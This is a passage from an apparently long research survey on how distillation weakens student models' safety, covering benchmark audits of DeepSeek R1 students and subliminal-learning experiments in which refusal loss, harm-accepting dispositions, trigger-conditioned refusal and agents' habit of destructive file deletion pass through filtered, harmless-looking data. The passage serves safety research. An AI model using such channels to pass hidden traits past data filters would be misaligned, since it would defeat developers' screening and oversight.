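| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| | Plain format | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% |
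| | Chat template | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% |

With the chat template, all three students became less safe on all four tests. The plain format reduced safety less. Gemma's rate of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench rose by 35.3 points with the template and 3.1 without it, and Llama's rate on HarmBench rose by 27.6 points with it and 17.6 without.

The measured damage also varies widely across tests. A developer who checked Gemma only on AdvBench, a list of 520 openly harmful requests, would have seen compliance rise from 0% to 4% and might have released the model. The same model complied with half the requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range.

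Llama's HarmBench scores are the least trustworthy part of the table. When Budathoki and colleagues repeated the plain-format training with reverse KL, and again with a mixture of forward and reverse KL, Llama's rate was about 12.5% both times, almost the same as before training. The 29.8% may therefore be peculiar to one training run. The judge is also questionable, because it was HarmBench's own classifier, which is based on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1* that a Llama model of this size was unreliable for scoring HarmBench, and they switched to GPT-4o.

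Having a safe teacher did little to protect the students. Plain fine-tuning on Dolly, with the chat template and no teacher, produced SORRY-Bench rates within about two points of those from distillation in all three families. On HarmBench, distillation was about as harmful as plain fine-tuning for Qwen and more harmful for Gemma and Llama. The other two tests can't be used for this comparison because some of the fine-tuning scores in the paper appear to be fractions printed as percentages. Small size doesn't explain the loss either, since the nine-billion-parameter Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 12% to 46% when the researchers fine-tuned it on Dolly in the chat template.

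### Whose template matters

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. To test this, they gave the student and teacher different formats. Before training, Gemma's rate was 16.0% on SORRY-Bench and Llama's was 12.2% on HarmBench.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
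| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

The large safety losses came when both teacher and student used the chat template. When the teacher used the plain format and the student used the chat template, Gemma's rate rose by only 2.3 points and Llama's by 1.3. If the student's template were the main cause, these students should also have lost a lot of safety. The paper names the student's template as the primary driver, but a few lines later it also attributes the losses to the shared chat template, which is the explanation the numbers support.

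The result is odd because half of the training loss is ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly's answers, and fine-tuning in the chat template was enough to raise Gemma's rate to 53% with no teacher. Adding a plain-format teacher seems to have prevented nearly all of that damage. Perhaps the teacher's probabilities, computed in a different format, conflicted with the Dolly answers, so the student learned less. The researchers report no task scores for the mismatched pairs, so it's impossible to tell whether a mismatched teacher is an easy way to protect a student or just stops it from learning.

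It is also unclear which versions of the models served as teachers. The paper introduces them as the standard chat versions, but one table's caption calls them fine-tuned. In that table, the Llama teacher scores 30.4 for overlap with reference answers. This is close to the 30.3 reported elsewhere in the paper for a version fine-tuned on Dolly in the chat template, and well above the untouched model's 20.2. The Gemma teacher's score matches neither version. If the teachers were fine-tuned this way, the students were copying models that had already lost some of their safety, and a great deal of it in Gemma's case.

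### Is the plain format a real protection?

Students trained in the plain format also gained less skill. Budathoki and colleagues measured skill by how closely an answer's wording matched a reference answer. Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template but only to 23.6 without it. The plain-format students may have stayed safer because they had changed less.

Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-format Llama student scored lower on skill than a Llama fine-tuned in the chat template, but complied with more HarmBench requests (29.8% versus 22.5%). That argument depends on the one score that their other two training runs did not reproduce.

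Their tests with a plain-format prompt provide better evidence. On SORRY-Bench, the original Gemma complied with 19.9% of requests in this format, while the student trained in the plain format complied with 41.0%. The rate rose from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. Plain-format training therefore damaged refusals, and testing in the chat template hid much of the damage. A company that runs the student behind its own interface controls the format and may get some protection, but someone who downloads the weights can use whichever format gets the model to comply.

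Mixing the formats is a poor compromise. With half of the examples in each, Gemma gained nearly as much skill as with the chat template alone (29.6 against 30.2), but its SORRY-Bench rate still rose from the original 16.0% to 38.9%. Changing the training loss worked about as well. With the chat template throughout, the rate was 41.3% with reverse KL and 38.1% with a mixture of forward and reverse KL, and neither lost any skill compared with forward KL.

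### A medical student that became less safe than its teacher

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* used narrower data than Dolly. The researchers sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B and used LoRA to train Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They put the cost at about $12. As the first section described, the student gave unsafe answers to 23 of 50 harmful prompts before training and 43 after, while the teacher gave 33.

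The experiment is evidence that training on harmless medical answers can make a model less safe, as also happened with Dolly. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' interpretation, that a safe model's skills were stolen without its safety, because the teacher had little safety to pass on. It gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of harmful prompts and was less safe than the student had been before training.

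The effect was smaller on a larger test of 5,000 harmful prompts, which the researchers created by having another model paraphrase each of a set of seed prompts about 100 times. The student gave unsafe answers to 65.3% of these prompts, compared with 48.9% for the teacher and 47.7% for the original Llama. The rise of about 18 points over the original Llama is less than half the 40-point rise on the small test. Because so many of the prompts paraphrase the same request, they also provide far less independent evidence than 5,000 distinct requests would.

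The teacher's scores on the small test are hard to reconcile. By the researchers' count, it answered only 14% of the prompts and refused the rest, yet the judge marked 66% of its responses as unsafe. At least half of its responses must therefore have been counted as refusals and also marked unsafe. Either the judge was flagging evasive answers or the refusal count was wrong.

It is also unclear how much skill the student acquired. Its answers to ordinary medical questions were less similar in meaning to the teacher's (0.42) than the original Llama's were (0.50) on one standard measure, although another measure showed a slight gain. The study did not test whether the student's medical answers were correct. It also did not train a version on the same questions with the datasets' own answers, which would show whether the teacher contributed to the damage.

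The amount of data seems to matter less than one might expect, since a small harmless dataset was apparently enough to increase unsafe answers. Training on only 1,000 examples from one dataset produced 34 unsafe answers to the 50 prompts, up from 23. Training on more than 20,000 examples from another produced 42. The datasets also differ in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

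### What DeepSeek's students learned from

The most widely used distilled models are the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released in early 2025. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and are based on Qwen and Llama models. Because they were so popular, researchers outside DeepSeek have audited them.

Guo and colleagues list 804,745 training examples by subject. About 78% are mathematics, code, science and logic, and the rest are "general", including writing, role-playing and factual questions. The list has no safety category. Some of the general examples come from the data DeepSeek used to train its earlier chat model, V3. These may include refusals, but Guo and colleagues don't say whether they do.

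The timing of R1's safety training matters more, because DeepSeek produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples with an early version of R1, before the reinforcement learning stage that rewarded harmless answers. For that stage, Guo and colleagues trained a separate model on 106,000 labeled examples to recognize unsafe responses. The students learned from answers written before this stage and received no reinforcement learning of their own.

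Even the finished R1 is not a very safe teacher. On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, it gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, compared with 17.6% for V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) also reports that R1 was more likely than V3 to produce harmful information.

DeepSeek's hosted service is much safer than the model alone. It checks each conversation against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review, and retracts answers that break its rules. With this system, the unsafe rate on the same test fell from 25.2% to 8.5%, and the share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 35% to 89%. Someone who downloads R1 or one of its students does not get this protection without building it themselves, which Guo and colleagues recommend.

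### Audits in English and Chinese

An audit needs to compare each student with the model it started from, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. According to Guo and colleagues, only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model with safety training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other five started from base models, which had been pretrained but had not received the chat and safety training that normally follows.

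*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter student in English against its true starting point. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), an audit from the telecom company China Unicom, tested all six students in Chinese. This table combines their results for the one pair that allows a true comparison before and after distillation. Each number is the share of harmful or successful attacks, so lower is safer.

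| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Instructions hidden or inserted in the input | 25.1% | 39.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Risky questions in Chinese | 6.9% | 3.5% |

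The distilled model did worse on five of the six English tests. Misuse of the code tool rose by far the most. The rise on the first test is smaller but reliable, since that test has 5,694 prompts. The cyberattack test has only 377 prompts, so its 4.8-point rise could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues write that distillation compromised the original safety performance "consistently in all the safety tests". Their own jailbreak results contradict this, showing a 7.5-point improvement across 810 prompts. They observed that R1 models sometimes recognized the danger while reasoning and then gave a relatively safe answer, which may explain the improvement. Greater caution in general probably doesn't explain it, because the distilled model refused only 4.4% of harmless prompts on XSTest, up from 2.4%, and had become more willing to answer most kinds of harmful request.

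Harmful-compliance rates also don't measure how useful a harmful answer is. When both models gave unsafe answers to the same request, two automated scorers rated the distilled model's answers as more helpful. As a phishing attacker, the distilled model scored 1.96 out of 5 for social skill, compared with 1.61 for the original. Better reasoning can make a model more dangerous even if it doesn't comply with harmful requests more often.

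The reasoning also contained harmful text. On the law-and-policy test, 54.0% of the distilled model's final answers and 59.6% of its chains of reasoning were unsafe. In some cases a model worked out how to carry out a harmful request before refusing it. An application that shows users the reasoning, or stores it where they can read it, would give them this text.

In Chinese, the same student gave harmful answers about half as often as the original Llama. The percentages are consistent with 16 harmful answers out of 463 questions, down from 32. The student also refused slightly more of the questions. However, its accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom suggest that the original Llama had seen little Chinese and that the DeepSeek data improved its grasp of the language. If so, some of the gain came from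 understanding the questions better, and might not have occurred in a model that already knew Chinese well.

### Five students without a true baseline

For the other five students, the China Unicom audit treated the chat versions of Qwen and Llama as the models before distillation. But DeepSeek started from the base versions, so the audit compares chat and safety training by Alibaba (for Qwen) or Meta (for Llama) with DeepSeek's distillation, each applied to the same base model. In this table, "responsible" answers are those that steer the user in a better direction.

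| Student | Harmful, chat version | Harmful, distilled | Responsible, chat version | Responsible, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.1% | 3.0% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Llama 8B | 3.7% | 3.0% | 44.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 63.3% | 52.7% |

The distilled versions gave fewer harmful answers in three cases and slightly more in two. They were usually worse at giving responsible guidance, and all of them did worse on multiple-choice questions about discrimination. The two smallest Qwen models specialize in mathematics, and their chat versions were already fairly unsafe, so it was easier for training on DeepSeek's data to improve on them.

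Distillation may have made all five students safer than they started, because they began as base models, which haven't been trained to refuse anything. The audit did not test the base models, so its results can't confirm this. But they do show that it is a mistake to describe five of the six students as chat models that lost their safety.

The low harm rates in Chinese also don't reliably predict results on other tests. Fu and colleagues measured average harmful compliance of 73% for a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student and 55% for an 8-billion-parameter one before applying the safety-training method described in the previous section. Their tests were mostly requests for dangerous help, while a large part of the Chinese test is about discrimination.

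### Adding safety back

The China Unicom researchers then tried to repair the models by fine-tuning R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples, which combined safety instructions with chains of reasoning meant to preserve the models' main skill. On average, the students' rate of harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, and their rate of responsible answers rose from 50.7% to 65.9%, above the 55.6% of the ordinary chat versions.

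The losses in performance were small. On a set of 500 math problems, the largest drop was 3.1 points, and one student model gained 1.1. On graduate-level science questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 5.0. All of the models got slightly worse at coding, losing between 0.3 and 4.1 points.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a distilled model that is both skilled and safe, but the test was a friendly one. The training data addressed discrimination and infringement of rights, which are also subjects of the benchmark. The researchers did not report how the repaired models responded to jailbreaks or English requests, or whether they had begun to refuse harmless questions. (Their text also says that refusals of risky questions rose by 18.39% across all seven models, but the table shows 8.39 points.)

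### Small models that their own developers distilled

Distillation doesn't have to leave a model unsafe. Two of the students that Budathoki and colleagues damaged had already been trained partly by distillation. Meta used the token probabilities of larger Llama models as targets while training the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, according to its model card. Google trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a larger model's probabilities, according to its technical report. Both developers distilled general ability during pretraining, then trained the model to chat and refuse.

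Before Budathoki and colleagues trained them further, the chat versions did well on the simplest test, AdvBench, where Llama complied with 3.0% of the requests and Gemma with none. Their rates on SORRY-Bench were higher, at 26.7% and 16.0%, but some of that benchmark's requests are for things that many developers allow.

The important difference from DeepSeek's students is the order of training. Meta and Google put safety training after distillation, so no later training could weaken it. DeepSeek's students ended their training with distillation, and the Dolly students had another round of distillation after their safety training. Order can't be the whole explanation, because these models also differ in their data and in how much safety training they had. But it suggests that developers would do well to add or repeat safety training as the last step.

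It also means that users can tell little about a model's safety from the label "distilled." They need to know what the developer did after distillation and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model since.

### The labs' warnings about unauthorized distillation

Anthropic (in February and October 2026) and OpenAI (in November) warned that companies that distill their models without permission end up with models that lack safeguards. They argue that a copier collects answers that demonstrate the model's abilities and has no reason to collect its refusals. The resulting model could help with cyberattacks or weapons in ways that the original would not.

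The best support for this would be a test of a copied model's safety before and after distillation. Anthropic's February statement describes how it says other companies gathered Claude's answers, but doesn't include results from any such test. Both companies would also have a commercial reason to oppose distillation even if the students were perfectly safe, because they sell access to the models being copied and forbid customers from using the answers to build competitors. Critics reply that the labs trained their own models on other people's work without asking, and that distillation is an ordinary technique that the labs use themselves.

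Still, the independent evidence supports part of the warning. Budathoki and colleagues showed that harmless data can weaken a student's refusals even when the teacher is a respectable chat model. The student in the medical study also became less safe after training on answers collected through an interface, which is the method the labs describe. But neither result depends on whether the distillation was authorized. Budathoki and colleagues used open-weight models that anyone may download, and a customer with a license to distill would get the same student from the same data.

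Permission to distill a model could affect safety indirectly. A company hiding its distillation may be less likely to add safety training or let outsiders test the result. A lab that licenses its model for distillation could supply refusals along with other answers, or require a safety test before release. These are reasonable guesses about how people behave, but the distillation experiments do not test them.

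DeepSeek is a useful case because both American companies have accused it of copying their models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining. DeepSeek gave R1 its own safety training, but R1's safeguards were still weaker than those of the best American models of its time. On DeepSeek's test, R1's unsafe rate was 25.2%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o, 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% for OpenAI's o1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the rivals' scores include the effect of any outside filters their developers used.

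## Experiments on traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The students in the previous section became less safe while learning from harmless answers, but plain fine-tuning on the same data, without a teacher, often reduced safety about as much. A student can also pick up a trait specific to its teacher, such as a preference or an attitude to risk, from answers that never mention it. Screening those answers for harmful text would not prevent this, because they contain none.

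### Owls and number sequences

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they named subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't refer to that trait. In their main experiment, they prompted a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy developed a preference for owls too (recounted in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). The effect also appeared when the first model wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

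Checking the meaning of training text doesn't prevent traits from passing through it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model's preference for dolphins passed to student models through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

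Unsafe behavior can pass in the same way. *Mechanist* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B only on safe answers. When an unsafe teacher model had written those answers, the student responded unsafely to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 18.3% when a regular teacher had written them and 20.3% before this training.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the effect is strongest between copies of one model. Suppose the teacher and student both start with the parameters θ0, and training on the trait moves the teacher by a small step Δ. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student has the same J because it starts from the same place, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out. If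 the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, it moves by

Δ_S = η·Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of the two steps shows whether they point the same way:

Δ·Δ_S = η·‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the unrelated output reflects any part of the teacher's change. Since Δ is the direction that gave the teacher its trait, the student's step strengthens the same trait.

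A simple example is a model with two parameters, a and b, whose visible output is a + b and whose hidden trait depends only on a. Training the teacher on the trait raises its a by 1, so its visible output also rises by 1. A student that starts with the teacher's original parameters and is trained to match this output will raise a and b by 0.5 each, because both affect the output equally. It acquires half of the trait without being trained on it. In a student with a different starting point, the parameters that affect the visible output might have nothing to do with the trait, and the proof no longer applies.

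The theorem covers only the first small step of training. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction during a long training run. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same parameters. The teacher trained on digits, and the student trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

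The student recognized 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its updates pointed only very slightly toward better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones). When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student still matched the extra outputs about as well.

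Blank and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's activations in a fairly consistent direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers it then generates teaches the student to make nearly the same shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed over half of the trait. Four preferences did not pass to students at all, and adding their directions to the model before fine-tuning had no effect either. These results suggest that subliminal learning works best for traits that a single direction can express, such as refusal.

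### How much lost refusal passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used the refusal direction to weaken teachers by controlled amounts. They subtracted multiples of it from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had each weakened model answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is

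τ = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − normal teacher's compliance)

The control student learned from the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's added compliance passed to the student, and a ratio of 1 means all of it did.

| Amount subtracted | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
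|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all ability to refuse. The Qwen student's safety declined more steadily, and at the highest setting it complied with 60% of harmful requests after training only on answers to harmless ones. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training resists the change better.

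The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers trained only one student per setting. They also did not subtract a random direction for comparison, so some of the damage could come from training on the output of any disturbed model. The Llama teacher showed such disturbance, giving incoherent answers 19% of the time at the highest setting. The Qwen teacher gave no incoherent answers, so its results are more convincing.

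### Science answers that change later choices

König and colleagues used copies of one model, but most distillation is between different models. Tang and Yen tested the more common case in *Imprinting*, using the harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B described in the first section. They trained this version on 22 short scenarios that each end in a decision, and trained a harm-avoiding version to make the opposite decisions. On ManagerBench, which tests such dilemmas, the harm-avoiding version avoided harm in 56.3% of cases, compared with 24.9% for the harm-accepting version.

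All the teachers then answered science and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. The training sets therefore had identical questions and no harmful requests or refusals. This table shows how often two of the students avoided harm on ManagerBench.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
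|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. The teachers differed by 31 points, and the students' differences of 28 and 23 points were 88% and 75% of that. Both percentages exceed the 61% that passed between copies of Qwen at König and colleagues' strongest setting, although the two studies test different behaviors.

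In one scenario, an AI managing a delivery fleet can halve delivery times if it accepts a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite student models listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes on the grounds that the industry already accepted such risks. The other chose safety, citing even a 5% chance of injury as a serious ethical concern.

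Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less likely to pursue their goals when only property was at risk. They had become more cautious in general, which doesn't mean they had become better at distinguishing serious harm from minor harm.

Qwen2.5-7B is an older relative of the teacher, so the Granite result is better evidence that a disposition can pass between model families. The effect was much weaker with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Ministral, from the same company as that teacher, showed the expected order with smaller differences, while the Granite students barely differed. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause of the weaker effect.

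Refusal showed no consistent pattern. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 42.1% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 48.9% for the student of the original teacher. A developer who relied on this test would have picked the harm-accepting teacher's student, even though it was more willing to put people at risk.

### Looking for the signal in the text

Tang and Yen looked for which tokens in the answers carried the disposition. At each token, they gave both teachers the same preceding text and compared their most likely next tokens. They call a token a divergence token if it was the most likely next token for the teacher that generated the answer but not for the other teacher. About 2% of tokens qualified. Most were ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome" that qualified only in some contexts, so a list of banned words would not catch them.

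Leaving the divergence tokens out of the training loss reduced the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had little effect on Qwen and slightly widened Granite's gap. The divergence tokens therefore contributed far more to the gap than their number suggests, but a substantial part of the signal came from elsewhere. Accuracy on new science questions changed by at most 3.4 points.

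Paraphrasing worked less well. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the answers, then trained all three students on each version. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers still avoided harm more often than the student trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers.

The effect also appeared without any text from the teacher. In a test of on-policy distillation, the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions and the teachers only scored them. Qwen avoided harm in 28.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the rates were 33.4% and 42.5%. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through an even narrower channel, a judge's scores for a student's whole answers.

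### Safety training after imprinting

Developers can add safety training after distillation, so Tang and Yen tested three kinds. One was fine-tuning on a public safety dataset. The other two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. General DPO used prompts from the same safety dataset, while targeted DPO used new scenarios modeled on ManagerBench. Each cell shows how often the student avoided harm, first with the original teacher and then with the harm-accepting one.

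| Later training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% / 31.0% | 44.7% / 28.1% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 3.1% / 3.5% | 7.6% / 4.1% |
| General DPO | 52.1% / 39.3% | 72.5% / 65.5% |
| Targeted DPO | 54.0% / 38.9% | 62.6% / 55.0% |

After safety fine-tuning, all four students almost stopped avoiding harm, and their compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench rose to 60% or more. Training on a dataset labeled as safety data does not guarantee a safer model.

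General DPO worked much better. It made the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoid harm far more often than the other Granite student had before DPO, and it narrowed the gap between the two from 16.6 to 7.0 points. The gap between the Qwen students barely changed. After general DPO, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 4% of HarmBench requests and the other Qwen student with 7%, so the student that refused more was again the one that avoided harm less often.

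### Agents that learned to delete

AI agents can also pass on habits, such as deleting a file when archiving it would be enough. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama-3.1-8B agent on 150 tasks where deletion was correct. They had it write 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, threw out every plan that contained a word such as "delete" or "remove," and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as "dealing with a suspicious file," the new copy chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

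Much of this increase was unrelated to deletion. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. All the trained teachers wrote short plans and committed to one action immediately, and students that copied this style sometimes chose a destructive action. In a stricter control, the teacher was trained on the deletion tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one, and its student reached 6.9%.

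The researchers therefore ran a second test in which agents could inspect files and accounts before acting, and their actions took effect. The biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student in the stricter control. This is the study's best evidence that the habit itself passed to the student.

Chance in training greatly affected the results. The three biased students in the first test chose destruction 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. When a second model checked 1,200 filtered plans, it found one that still contained a destructive command. Deleting that plan and retraining raised the second student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. In the latest version of the paper, Dang and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about which settings weaken the effect, and a difference between larger and smaller teachers disappeared in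 a larger test.

The filter may also have created part of the signal. It removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the surviving plans covered a different mix of tasks. Each plan could then look harmless even if the selection as a whole carried information about the teacher.

The evidence for transfer between model families is weak here. Three Qwen students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for the original Qwen, and one of them scored 3.6%. The average rise of 9 points is smaller than the 15-point rise that harmless random tasks produced in Llama.

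### Knowledge and conditional behavior

Mansurov and colleagues compared two hidden properties in the same experiment. One was knowledge of a benchmark, which they gave to teachers by training them on its questions. The other was the conditional refusal described in the second section, in which a teacher refuses only when certain words appear. Students learned from either the teachers' written answers or their token probabilities, on either ordinary instructions or number sequences.

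Test knowledge appeared to pass through all four channels. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher with knowledge of the material, and 47.4% after training on sequences from an ordinary teacher. The evidence from GPQA, a harder science test, is much weaker. The same comparison gave 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of three questions out of 198, and most conditions had only one training run.

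Conditional refusal passed mainly through token probabilities, with other triggers as well as the common-word trigger described earlier. Averaged over four kinds of trigger, students trained on written text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the untrained models, while students trained on probabilities refused 20.5%. A conditional behavior appears in written answers only if the condition comes up, but it can leave traces in the probabilities even when the teacher answers normally.

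Dang and colleagues found something similar. They trained a teacher to destroy things only after a particular phrase, and its students did not inherit the behavior. The result isn't conclusive, though, because their teacher had learned the behavior less strongly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) did pass on a hidden conditional behavior subliminally, along with a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, but success depended on the exact setup. Conditional behaviors seem harder to pass on, but a developer can't rely on distillation to remove them.

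### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

The most practical negative result comes from CTGT, a company that sells models of the kind it tested. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model avoids or softens many topics that are sensitive in China, and the researchers tested whether GPT-OSS-120B would do the same after training.

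The experiment paired each sensitive question with a similar one about another country, to separate censorship from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects. For example, a question about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward was paired with one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs of political questions, answers from DeepSeek, the teacher, scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese topic than on the matched one. The gap was −1.4 points for the student and +0.4 for GPT-OSS before training. If a quarter of the teacher's gap had passed to the student, the student's gap would have been about 11 points.

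CTGT has an obvious interest in showing that models trained this way are free of Chinese censorship. But it published its questions and evaluation code, and an independent study, *R1dacted* (2025), found a similar result in the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to these models, which censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them.

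The same study showed that censorship transfers easily when the training data contain examples of it. After training on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave censored answers to 95.5% of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. Its scores on three reasoning tests changed little. CTGT's result therefore can't be relied on for training sets that include even a few political questions.

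### Which traits pass between which models

The starting model seems to matter most when the data have no meaning, as with number sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favorite in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent.

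Still, a shared starting model isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control. With the same starting model, 97% did, and their median increase was 35 points. With a different architecture, 14% did, and their median increase was 2.5 points.

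Imprinting transferred between model families much more strongly, perhaps because its training data were explanations in English. Different models process a list of numbers very differently, but they have all learned what words mean. If one teacher explains things more cautiously, a student from any family could pick that up. Imprinting also survived paraphrasing by other models, which fits this account and would make it closer to ordinary imitation than to the owl experiment.

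The type of data matters even when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B teachers to give harmful advice or criticism, then used them to train fresh copies of the model on harmless prompts. They measured how often each student gave coherent but harmful answers. For comparison, the rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

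| What the student learned from | Varied everyday requests | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Math problems passed on far less of the harmful behavior, even though there were six times as many. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of behavior a student acquires, and the data determine how much.

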